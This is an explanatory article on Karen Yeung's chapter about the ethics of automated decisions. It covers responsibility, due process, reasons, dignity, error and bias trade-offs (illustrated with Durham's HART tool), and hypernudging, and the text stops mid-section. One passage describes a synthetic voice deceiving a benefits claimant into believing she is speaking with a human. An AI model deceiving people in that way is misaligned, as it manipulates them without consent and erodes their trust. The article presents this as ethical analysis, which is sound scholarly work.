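# Karen Yeung's "Why Worry about Decision-Making by Machine?"

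## The chapter's question, scope and terms

*Why Worry about Decision-Making by Machine?* is a book chapter by the legal scholar Karen Yeung on the ethics of letting computer systems make decisions about people. It appeared on 12 September 2019 in *Algorithmic Regulation*, an Oxford University Press collection that Yeung edited with Martin Lodge of the London School of Economics. By then retailers, political campaigns and criminal justice authorities were using software to sort people and to make or inform decisions about them, and public anxiety about the practice was rising. Yeung tries to work out what people are anxious about.

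Yeung was then a professorial fellow in law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham. The volume she edited with Lodge has eleven chapters on normative concerns, public-sector uses and the governance of algorithms, and hers comes directly after their introduction. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by The Living Library, they compiled the collection because it was far from clear that existing legal and other oversight could hold the power of algorithms to account.

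Around the same time, Yeung was writing a longer study on related topics as rapporteur for an expert committee of the Council of Europe. (The Council is the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the European Union.) Her draft, *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, is dated 9 November 2018. The final version, *Responsibility and AI*, came out in September 2019, the same month as the chapter. Its main question is who should bear responsibility when AI systems cause damage or violate rights, and Yeung organises much of it by the articles of the Convention and by models of legal liability. It overlaps considerably with the chapter, as both discuss due process, discrimination, personalisation and the loss of human contact. This account of the chapter is based on its abstract, its detailed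 table of contents, passages quoted by other writers, and the Council of Europe study, which is named wherever it is the source.

### Algorithmic regulation

Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* quotes Yeung and Lodge's full definition of their subject. In plainer terms, somebody sets a goal in advance. A system then continuously collects data from the people and things it governs, computes the current state of affairs from that data, and adjusts its own operation (or prompts someone to adjust it) to limit a risk or change how people behave.

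The wording comes almost unchanged from Yeung's 2017 article, also called *Algorithmic regulation*. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in a third text with that title, trace it to the regulation scholar Julia Black, for whom regulating means setting a standard, gathering information and intervening when behaviour departs from the standard. They also describe research on the ride-hailing company Uber that shows these parts working together. Uber's app measures whether drivers comply and steers what they do, and drivers know that the company can exclude them from the platform. Although Uber stresses its drivers' autonomy, in practice they can hardly disobey.

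"Algorithmic regulation" can also mean the regulation *of* algorithms by law and other institutions. Ulbricht and Yeung regard the ambiguity as useful because the two activities shape each other. The 2019 volume covers both.

Yeung's chapter covers some systems that fall outside this definition of algorithmic regulation. Regulatory Frontlines presents her worries as challenges of algorithmic regulation, but the chapter's abstract ties them to algorithmic decision-making systems. For example, a lender's program that refuses everyone below a fixed income makes decisions about people by machine, but it does not monitor anything continuously or refine itself.

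### Decisions that no human makes

In the abstract, Yeung asks "what, precisely, are we concerned with when we worry about decision-making by machine?" She calls the question deceptively simple, and a refused loan illustrates why. The applicant might be angry that nobody would hear her out, think the computer had her income wrong, or resent that the lender had inferred things about her from her browsing. The lender could fix one of these complaints about decision-making by machine and leave the others untouched.

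Yeung restricts the inquiry to fully automated systems, which make decisions about people that take effect without a human making or approving them. An online lender uses such a system if its program scores each application, compares the score with a threshold and sends out the refusal without any employee opening the file. A high-street bank that runs the same program falls outside the inquiry if a loan officer reads the score alongside the application and then decides. The two lenders may well refuse the same people, but the bank's applicant can ask somebody for reasons. That person might notice that the applicant changed jobs last month, and might answer to a superior for getting the decision wrong.

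Designers often deliberately leave the final choice to a human. In the Council of Europe study, Yeung observes that many AI applications offer their output as a recommendation, so the user keeps formal authority over what happens, and that this may matter a good deal when assigning responsibility. That authority is merely formal when, for example, an officer approves every score without reading the file.

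Some systems are hard to place on either side of the line. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss work by Bellanova and de Goede on security systems that flag people, such as air travellers, for further scrutiny by human officers. Bellanova and de Goede place these flags somewhere between a recommendation and an automatic sanction. An officer decides what to do with the traveller, but software has already singled her out, which people find inconvenient and worrying even when nothing further happens.

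The restriction makes the analysis clearer, because when no official is involved, whatever is troubling about the decision must lie in the automation, the data or the institution that chose to automate. But it also excludes much of the practice that first alarmed people, including the risk scores that Yeung describes in the study as informing custody and sentencing decisions, primarily in the United States. Several of her worries probably apply to those cases in weaker form. For example, a judge who sees only a score can explain little beyond it.

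### Three sources of worry

Yeung finds three broad sources of ethical anxiety: the decision process, its outputs, and the use of machine decision-making systems to make predictions about people and personalise the services they receive. She groups ten specific concerns under these sources, then turns to how societies should respond.

| Part of the chapter | What it covers | Pages |
|---|---|---|
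| Process-based concerns | No human able to take responsibility; no participation, due process or chance to contest; unlawful or unfair inputs and algorithms; lack of transparency and reasons; dehumanised decisions | 24–31 |
| Outcome-based concerns | Errors; biased or discriminatory outputs; imitation of human traits and emotional responses | 31–34 |
| Prediction and personalisation | "Hypernudging"; population-wide surveillance through data | 34–37 |
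| Response | A vocabulary of justice, rights, wrongs and harms | 37–43 |

A process-based concern is an objection to how a decision-maker reaches a decision, and it can hold even when the result is correct. An outcome-based concern is an objection to what the system produces. Yeung spends about seven pages on process, more than twice as many as on either of the other two sources of concern, which suggests that she thought the neglected problems lay there.

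Yeung's scheme needs a category for concerns about prediction and personalisation, alongside process and outcome. The chapter's headings only partly show this division, because process and outcome share a section on automated decision-making systems, while prediction and personalisation have a separate one. The third category covers "hypernudging", Yeung's term for steering people by continually tailoring the choices in front of them on the basis of profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data about that person and others. When an online shop rearranges itself for each visitor, the software decides by itself what the visitor sees, but the visitor chooses what to click. The shop has not refused the visitor anything, so there is no ruling to appeal against, and often no result that anyone could check for accuracy.

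Complaints about discrimination can concern either the process or the outcome of a decision. A lender that feeds applicants' ethnicity into its model invites an objection to the process. If the model never receives ethnicity but still turns away qualified applicants from one group far more often than others, the objection is to the outcome. Yeung treats these as separate problems, and a lender could have either without the other.

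### Harm and wrong

The scheme depends on a distinction between harms and wrongs that lawyers and philosophers use routinely but people tend to blur in everyday speech. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as lost money, liberty or health. A wrong is a violation of someone's rights, and it may occur without material harm.

Suppose an online lender uses a program to reject an applicant whose debts would have ruled her out at any bank, and gives her no reasons and no way to reply. She is no worse off than she would have been under the fairest procedure, because she was never going to get the loan. But if she had a right to reasons or to a hearing, the lender has wronged her. If a loan officer instead hears an applicant out, treats him courteously and correctly refuses him, the applicant has suffered a real setback, perhaps a serious one, but nobody has wronged him.

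In the Council of Europe study, Yeung makes a closely related distinction between violations of human rights and tangible harm to health, property or the environment. One of her examples is Facebook's 2016 removal of the famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing napalm in the Vietnam War. On her reading, the removal can count as a violation of the right to freedom of expression and information, though it caused no substantial tangible harm. A self-driving car that injures a wild animal causes tangible harm without violating a human right, while one that kills a pedestrian causes tangible harm and also violates a human right.

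The photograph is the most important example for automated decisions, and also the most open to dispute. Yeung argues that Facebook would be legally responsible even if an algorithm had removed the picture on its own and no designer had foreseen it, because responsibility for violating human rights does not depend on proof of fault. She adds that this holds only where national law obliges private companies, as well as states, to respect those rights. Elsewhere, a critic can fairly reply that Facebook made a poor editorial choice but violated nobody's legal rights. The law on tangible harm is more varied. Legislators can base liability on intention or negligence, impose it without fault, or require insurance, and Yeung regards the choice among these as a matter of social policy.

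In the chapter, the distinction matters mainly for process-based concerns. Yeung writes, in a sentence quoted by Regulatory Frontlines, that these may touch the right of individuals to dignity and respect "without necessarily generating material harm or damage". Treating them separately makes sense only if people can be wronged by the way others treat them, whatever the result. Someone who believes that only consequences matter will disagree, and will object to a bad procedure only because it leads to mistakes, distress or distrust. On that view, process-based concerns are indirect concerns about outcomes, and a sufficiently accurate machine would resolve most of them.

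The distinction between process and outcome is not the same as the distinction between wrongs and harms. A discriminatory refusal, for example, is an outcome that is both a wrong and a setback. The boundary of "harm" can also vary. Yeung notes that some common-law systems compensate emotional distress in personal injury cases, so a humiliating procedure might count as harmful in one country and merely as disrespectful in another.

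### Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation

When Yeung wrote, Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) already gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains "automated" as carried out without human intervention. On that reading, the article covers the online lender's refusals if losing a loan is significant enough, but not the high-street bank's, at least if the officer really decides. Courts and legislators have since had to work out how strictly to interpret "solely".

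The right has three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must lay down suitable safeguards, but the article does not list a minimum. Organisations may base these decisions on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and must have safeguards in place in either case.

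The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, has a comparable provision. As Yeung summarises the modernised version, nobody should be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered. People also have a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, a right not listed among Article 22's minimum safeguards.

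Article 22 mainly addresses the first of Yeung's three sources of worry, the decision process. The rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision are procedural protections, which correct errors and bias only when somebody complains and a reviewer finds the fault. The article covers profiling only as part of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Much everyday personalisation, such as the order in which a shop displays its goods, may not have such effects.

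## Worries about how a machine decides

Ruth, a hypothetical warehouse worker with a bad back, claims a disability benefit. To qualify, she must be unable to do any paid work for the next year. She fills in an online form, and her doctor sends her medical records. A program trained on past claims scores her claim, compares the score with a threshold and emails her a refusal the same evening. Nobody at the benefits agency has opened her file. The refusal is still correct. Ruth could do a desk job, so any careful official applying the same rule to the same evidence would also have refused her.

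Yeung lists five process-based concerns. Ruth's case is a hard test for all of them because she cannot complain of a mistake, so any grievance she has must be about how the agency reached its decision.

### No human able to take responsibility

The first worry on Yeung's list is that no human can take responsibility for the decision. Unlike the loan applicant at the high-street bank, Ruth has no official she can ask to defend the refusal. The agency arguably owes an answer both to her, because she has to live with the result, and to the public, because it spends money on the public's behalf.

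In the Council of Europe study, Yeung sets out Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. He argues that developers of learning machines often meet neither condition. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its developers can only infer its behaviour by testing it. Some systems keep learning after release and have to make errors to improve. The developer may also be far away when something goes wrong. Matthias concludes that as control passes from the developer to the machine and its surroundings, it becomes unjust to blame the developer for what the machine does. Most scholars think the machine cannot be blamed either, because it lacks the intentions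 and awareness that moral responsibility requires.

Yeung doubts that a machine's autonomy breaks the chain of causation between developer and outcome, but she objects mainly to Matthias's starting point, a "choice-based" theory that asks whether the agent's conduct deserves blame. In her view, this neglects victims, who have an interest in the security of their person and property whatever the developer knew or chose. Legal systems weigh the interests of agents and victims against each other. European product liability law, for instance, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without requiring proof of fault.

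Even under negligence law, which does take conduct into account, developers are liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Yeung discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle with shopping bags on the handlebars, and the software mistook her for another car. Uber's developers probably could not have foreseen that particular mistake, but they could well have foreseen that the car would misclassify some oddly shaped object and that somebody might die as a result.

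This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that victims must bear the losses from a machine's mistakes. A defender of Matthias could still object that it doesn't address his point, because making a company pay is different from showing that it deserves blame. Matthias himself wanted a way to address the gap through law and moral practice.

Neither side of that dispute helps Ruth much, since she has no damage to recover for and no mistake to blame on anyone. The agency chose to use the program and remains answerable for it as an institution, but she lacks a person who considered her claim and will stand by the refusal. The agency could partly meet this need by appointing an official to answer for the program's decisions, although that official would be defending a judgment he or she never made.

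### No participation, due process or chance to contest

Ruth also had no chance to speak to anyone before the decision, and she cannot challenge it afterwards unless the agency offers an appeal. In the Council of Europe study, Yeung writes that people subject to data-driven profiling have almost no practical opportunity to take part in a decision or to challenge its outcome, reasoning or data. She connects this to the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. She also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for cases in which prosecutors, judges or lawyers cannot check how a police AI system reached its conclusions. Hildebrandt would require such systems to log what they did and how they reached the result, so that others could review it.

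One of the two reasons for giving claimants due process is that it makes decisions more accurate. Ruth knows things about her back that no medical record contains, such as how long she can sit before the pain becomes unbearable. Nothing she could have said would have changed the result, but the agency did not know that when it refused her, and the next claimant might know something that would. The agency was therefore careless to decide without hearing from her.

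The other reason is that the decision concerns Ruth's life, so she should have a part in it even if her contribution doesn't improve the result. If people can be wronged without being harmed, this reason gives her as strong a complaint after a correct refusal as after a mistaken one.

An agency that fully automates its decisions could still give claimants a hearing by showing them the data it holds, inviting corrections and letting them appeal to an official. Human bureaucracies have often refused to listen to anybody. But automation can make a formal right of appeal less useful. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, point out that people who cannot tell which criteria counted against them are less able to detect, prove and contest unfair treatment. Personalised decisions make this harder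 still, because people cannot easily compare their treatment with anyone else's. If Ruth does not know which entry in her file mattered, she can appeal only by saying that she disagrees.

### Unlawful or unfair inputs

Suppose the agency's program also uses nationality, because past claims by foreign nationals failed more often. Ruth is a foreign national, but this input did not change her result, because her score would have fallen below the threshold anyway.

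Ruth still seems to have a complaint. An official who marked her down for being foreign would have wronged her, even if they then refused her claim for good reasons. The agency owes every claimant a decision on lawful and relevant grounds, including those whose claims would have failed anyway. It is less clear whether Ruth would also have a legal remedy. Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and national origin in the enjoyment of Convention rights, but the agency could argue that it treated her no worse than anyone else with the same back condition.

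An input can be unfair without being a protected characteristic. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, the legal scholars Pasquale and Malgieri examine a proposal to score benefit claims by the words in them and the relationships between those words. The software would pick out claims that resemble ones already known to be good, without understanding the text. The purpose is benign, since the scores would extend programmes that speed up payment for urgent and obvious cases. But if Ruth's agency used such scores to refuse claims, hers would depend partly on her doctor's vocabulary, which has nothing to do with whether she can work.

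Ruth may be better off with a program in one respect. An auditor with access to the software can list the variables it uses, whereas an official's prejudice may never appear in the file. Orwat and colleagues report the argument that programmed decision rules can even help to prove discrimination. However, the list of variables may be misleading, because a variable such as postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Orwat and colleagues also observe that an automated system applies the same rules to everyone, so a small bias can affect a large part of the population, while a prejudiced official affects only the people whose cases he handles.

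This is the least machine-specific of the five concerns. Ruth's objection to the use of her nationality is valid even though the refusal was right, but it would apply equally to a human decision.

### Transparency, explanation and reasons

Yeung puts transparency, explainability and reason-giving under one heading. The agency could do three separate things for Ruth here:

- disclose the code, so that she or an expert could inspect the program;
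- explain the output, by telling her which facts about her counted and how;
- justify the decision, by showing that the law and the evidence support a refusal.

It could easily do one without the others. If it sent Ruth the code and the trained model, she would have a mass of numbers she could not interpret. She might learn from an accurate explanation that she lost points for submitting her form at night, which is a poor reason for a low score. And an official could write a flawless legal justification for a refusal that the program had reached on other grounds.

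Yeung treats the right to know the reasons for a seriously adverse decision as part of the right to a fair hearing. She describes several obstacles to exercising it. Some neural networks produce results that even their developers cannot explain in intelligible terms. Outsiders may struggle to assess the quality and origin of the training data. Many organisations also keep their algorithms secret, usually arguing that disclosure would help people game the system.

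*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025, concerned how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit reference company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the General Data Protection Regulation requires. The court enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

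According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret.

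The CJEU thus requires an explanation and treats disclosure of code as a poor substitute. Under the same standard, Ruth might learn that the program relied on a record that she can sit for two hours at a time, and that a figure under thirty minutes would have changed the result. This would be useful even though the refusal was correct, because she could check the entry, avoid a hopeless appeal, and apply again if her back got worse. To learn why being able to sit for two hours should disqualify anybody, she would still need a justification, which starts from the legal test and not from the program.

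Chatbots can now write justifications too. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in unemployment benefit appeals. The software would analyse hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign or revise it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Formally, this falls outside Yeung's inquiry, because a human approves each decision. Pasquale worries that referees will sign whatever plausible text they receive to get through more cases. Experts he cites warn that an appeal to a district court might not correct a wrong ruling, because the court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

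Pasquale would object even if the software's drafts were accurate. He thinks the software differs from a law clerk who drafts opinions for a judge, because a clerk has some experience of the world, whereas generative AI merely predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word). He adds that the comparison may not matter, because some decision-makers have a legal duty to think about a case themselves. His main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. A minister had to consider certain representations before deciding and relied on a summary of them. The judges held that the minister had to know what the representations said and form his own view.

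The point about tokens is the weaker of the two, because how a model produces its text has little bearing on whether its reasons are sound, and Ruth can check those reasons whoever or whatever wrote them. The argument from the duty to consider is stronger because it does not depend on what the software can do. But that duty came from a statute that gave a particular decision to a particular minister, so it is weak support for a general right for benefit claimants. Pasquale accepts that simple, low-stakes decisions need little or no human thought. His example is ticketing a driver filmed running a red light. He also admits that courts may find it very hard to tell afterwards whether an official really considered a case.

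Ruth's complaint about reasons therefore depends on what the agency told her. If it truthfully explained how the program scored her, and correctly explained why the law supports a refusal, she has most of what reasons are meant to provide. But if the program produced only a score and a chatbot then composed a convincing legal rationale for it, the agency misled her about why it refused her, even if everything the rationale said about the law was true.

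### Dehumanised decision-making

An agency could in principle fix all of this by naming an accountable official, hearing claimants, removing the improper inputs and giving honest reasons. Some people would still object that no human being had thought about Ruth.

In the Council of Europe study, Yeung warns that large-scale profiling risks treating people "as objects rather than as moral subjects". On the argument from dignity, respecting Ruth means recognising, when making an important decision about her life, that she has plans and a point of view of her own, and that she can understand and resent what others do to her. A program doesn't recognise this and only matches her record against other people's. An agency that leaves the decision entirely to the program therefore treats her as an item to sort. If the argument is sound, it applies even if the refusal was correct.

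*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* raises a more practical version of this worry. It argues that tools built on statistical patterns can mishandle atypical cases and weaken citizens' claims to individual consideration. This is a serious worry for claimants with rare conditions, but it does not apply to Ruth, whose case was ordinary and whose result was right.

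The strongest reply to the dignity argument is that human officials may show no more respect. An official with sixty files to clear by the end of the day may glance at Ruth's, tick a box and send her a form letter. His decision takes into account nothing about her that the program's did not, so if the program's decision wronged her, his seems to wrong her too. Defenders of human decisions can say that the official might have noticed something unusual, and at least knew that he was turning down a person. But Ruth does not benefit from attention he could have given her file if he didn't give it.

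Officials can also despise claimants, which a program presumably cannot do. The psychology study *For Me or Against Me?* found that people reacted less negatively to unfavourable decisions from AI than to those from humans, because they thought the AI was fairer. This does not refute the dignity argument, since people can be wrong about how fairly they are treated, but it is evidence against assuming that claimants always find a machine's refusal more degrading than an official's.

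The form-letter objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a human signature is enough for respect. A consistent defender of the dignity argument must also condemn the sixty-file official and ask for attentive decisions, which are expensive. Full automation is then the extreme case, because nobody could have paid attention, however light the workload. The argument also seems stronger for some decisions than for others. Judging whether to believe Ruth's account of her pain probably takes some understanding of her as a person, while checking whether someone has reached pension age takes none.

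### How benefit claimants see it

Opinion research can show whether people in Ruth's position share these worries, though dignity is too contested for it to settle. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) report on workshops with 60 people in four countries. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They also valued "negotiability", the researchers' term for being able to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. The cases they discussed were hypothetical, and most participants did not regard such decisions as part of their daily lives.

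Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, ran three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain, including people who claim benefits. In the first two, participants rated their preference between a public servant and an AI program from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The researchers varied how much faster the program was and how many more people it wrongly rejected. Some participants answered for themselves, while others guessed how the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would answer.

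Most people would accept some loss of accuracy for a quicker decision. To wait one week less, American participants would accept about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections, and British participants about 5. Claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. In the third study, in which Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, which suggests that part of the difference lies in how people value speed.

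The British study also included a program that was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant. Participants still leaned slightly towards the human, with an average answer of 45.4. This is roughly what we would expect if people care about process as well as results, though some participants may not have believed that the program was as accurate as the researchers said. The study also did not ask whether participants felt respected.

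Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that claimants could seek redress if they thought a rejection unfair. The participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences about automated decisions. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to let AI decide, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that asked only the general public about its program would probably overestimate how favourably people like Ruth view it.

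## Worries about what a machine decides and predicts

Ruth's refusal was correct. Most people who distrust automated decisions probably worry first about errors. Yeung lists error as one of three concerns about outcomes, along with discriminatory results and the imitation of human traits and emotional responses.

### Erroneous decisions

Suppose Ruth's agency also runs a program that looks for fraud and suspends payment on every claim it flags, without an official reading the file first. (This illustrative example, including its numbers, does not come from Yeung's chapter.) The agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1%, or 100, are fraudulent. The program catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of the 585 people who lose their payments have committed fraud.

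The agency could truthfully advertise the program as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more flags than catching most of the fraudulent ones. A claimant whose rent is due cares how often a flag is right, and overall accuracy is almost no guide to that.

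The agency could raise the threshold for a flag, so that fewer honest people lose their payments but more fraud gets through. More data cannot settle how many honest claimants may go without money for each fraud the agency stops, because that is a question of policy.

A program's error rate can also change after testing. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, the chapter after Yeung's, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain that these programs rely on correlations in past data, not on causes. Test results predict future performance only if future cases resemble the test cases. A filter that recognised spam in 1995 might fail on the emails of 2017.

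### Discriminatory results

The 495 false flags may not be spread evenly across groups of claimants. Suppose there are two groups, each with a fraud rate of 1%, and the program catches 90% of the fraud in both.

| | Honest claimants | Rate of false flags | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 7,920 | 2.5% | 198 | 72 | 27% |
| Smaller group | 1,980 | 15% | 297 | 18 | 6% |
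| Everyone | 9,900 | 5% | 495 | 90 | 15% |

The smaller group makes up a fifth of the honest claimants but suffers three-fifths of the mistakes. An auditor who checked only the totals would miss this, because they are the same as before.

A program can produce biased results even if nobody intends it and the program never receives group membership as an input. In the Council of Europe study, Yeung writes that bias can come from the developers, the model, the training data or the way an organisation uses the system. She thinks biased results can seriously wrong people, especially when they add to the disadvantages of groups that have long been worse off.

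Defining an unbiased result is harder. One standard requires equal error rates, so that honest people in both groups face the same risk of a false flag. Another requires a flag to be equally reliable for claimants in either group. Scantamburlo and colleagues report proofs that a program generally cannot meet such standards together. The conflict arises when the groups differ in their underlying rates and the predictions are imperfect.

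Suppose 60 of the larger group's 8,000 claims are fraudulent, and 40 of the smaller group's 2,000. If the program catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in each group, its error rates are the same for both. But only 12% of the flagged claims in the larger group are fraudulent, compared with 27% in the smaller. To make flags equally reliable while catching the same share of fraud in each group, the program would have to wrongly flag honest claims in the smaller group at about 2.7 times the rate in the larger. A claimant could reasonably call either arrangement unfair.

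### The Durham police's risk tool

Scantamburlo and colleagues apply these ideas to the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed with Cambridge University. HART forecast whether, within two years, someone under arrest would commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or none (low risk). It consisted of 509 decision trees, each a series of if-then questions about matters such as age and past offences. Each tree cast one vote, and the category with the most votes became the forecast. Custody officers used the forecasts as advice, so HART falls outside Yeung's inquiry into fully automated decisions, but its validation figures are unusually detailed.

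The developers trained HART on 104,000 custody decisions from 2008 to 2012. A validation study then tested it on 14,882 decisions from 2013.

| Measure on the 2013 cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecasts that were correct | 62.8% |
| Serious offenders whom HART had rated high risk | 52.75% |
| High-risk forecasts that were correct | 33.83% |
| High-risk forecasts where the person committed no offence | 12.06% |
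| Low-risk forecasts where the person committed a serious offence | 2.38% |

Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate that random guesses in proportion to the actual outcomes would have been right 41% of the time. Simply calling everybody moderate risk would have been right more often, 48% of the time, and HART did better than both. But two-thirds of the people it rated high risk did not commit a serious offence within the two years, though most of them committed a lesser one.

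The police had deliberately chosen to err towards false alarms. Senior officers helped to set the balance, and they treated missing a serious offender as worse than raising a false alarm. "Not all errors are equal," says Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. But false alarms could also harm the people being rated. Those with a moderate rating could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution, while those with a high rating could not, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*.

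The validation study did not give the sizes of the protected groups, so nobody can tell from it whether HART's errors fell evenly across them. HART used postcodes, which its developers admitted might create a feedback loop. If the police patrol high-risk postcodes more heavily, they make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. Such a loop could also make the tool look more accurate than it is, since the extra arrests would seem to confirm its forecasts. The developers replied that no single variable could determine a forecast built from hundreds of decision trees, but several variables that all reflect past policing could still push the forecast in the same direction.

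Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refining the model and meet ethical and legal requirements, as Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials, which wants a ban on such tools, says HART's use ended in 2021 and obtained figures showing that the police assessed 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times.

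### Human error

Officials make mistakes too, and Coglianese lists their limitations in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, including fatigue, poor memory, confirmation bias and implicit racial and gender bias. Groups of officials have further problems. He argues that a government deciding whether to automate faces a choice of "digital algorithms versus human algorithms", and should compare a program with the officials it would replace rather than with an ideal.

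Durham made roughly that comparison. Its custody officers and HART both assessed people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, and researchers followed those people for two years. According to Thompson, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. The gap was wider for low-risk forecasts, at 78.8% for HART and 66.5% for the officers. HART's forecasts used three categories, so picking one at random would be right only a third of the time, and Fair Trials is mistaken in calling 53.8% no better than flipping a coin.

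Results elsewhere are mixed. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite one study in which machine learning looked likely to improve bail decisions substantially, and another in which a widely used American risk tool was no more accurate or fair than untrained people recruited online. Coglianese's comparison therefore has to be made separately for each use. Where the program is more accurate, he has a good answer to the worry about error, and someone who objects only to mistakes should prefer the program.

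It answers the worry about discrimination less completely. Suppose the agency's officials would wrongly stop 600 honest claims, at the same rate in both groups, so that 120 of them came from the smaller group. The program would wrongly stop only 495, but 297 of those would come from the smaller group. Replacing the officials with the program would reduce the total number of mistakes but leave the smaller group much worse off.

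Better accuracy also does not answer Ruth's complaints about process, since none of them depended on a mistake. Coglianese can reply that officials, too, are often inscrutable and unaccountable, but accuracy figures cannot support that claim because it is about how officials decide.

### Imitation of human traits

Yeung's remaining outcome-based concern is machines that seem human. In the Council of Europe study, she describes synthetic voices, simulated images of people and robots that appear emotionally sensitive. Some are so convincing that people may not realise they are artificial, and she expects criminals to use them for fraud.

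Suppose the agency telephones Ruth to refuse her application, using a warm synthetic voice that sighs and says, "I know how hard this must be," and she thinks she is talking to a person. The refusal is still correct, and the call may even comfort her. If she later learns that the caller was a machine and feels cheated, she is objecting to being deceived.

That objection fits poorly under outcomes, because nobody could find the fault by checking the agency's decisions for errors or bias. Yeung's own account of deception in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) treats deceiving people as a wrong in itself because it controls them without their consent, and bases the right not to be deceived on dignity and respect. On this view, Ruth's complaint belongs with the process-based concerns, close to dehumanised decision-making.

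Yeung's placement has some merit, though. The voice and its sighs are outputs of the system, and they can lead to ordinary harm, as when a fraudster uses them to obtain someone's bank details. Part of the worry would also remain if the agency announced at the start of the call that the voice was synthetic, because Ruth might still dislike hearing sympathy that nobody felt. Yeung discusses a similar loss with robot carers, which she fears may replace real compassion with efficient service. A society with less human contact is plausibly a bad outcome, and disclosure does not prevent it. But the deception itself, which disclosure does prevent, is a wrong in how the agency treats Ruth.

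### Hypernudging

Prediction and personalisation, Yeung's third source of worry, also raise the problem of deception. A nudge, a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging customers. In a hypernudge, software continually rearranges the choices for each person.

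Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, but the hump is the same for everyone, ambulances included, while the app notices a missed turning and immediately suggests a new route. In systems like this, data flows in three directions:

- The software adjusts each person's choices in response to what that person does.
- The company stores the data and can reuse it for other purposes.
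- The software also adjusts each person's choices in light of trends across the whole population.

One change to such a system can affect millions of people at once. Facebook, for example, altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' News Feeds to see whether their own posts would change.

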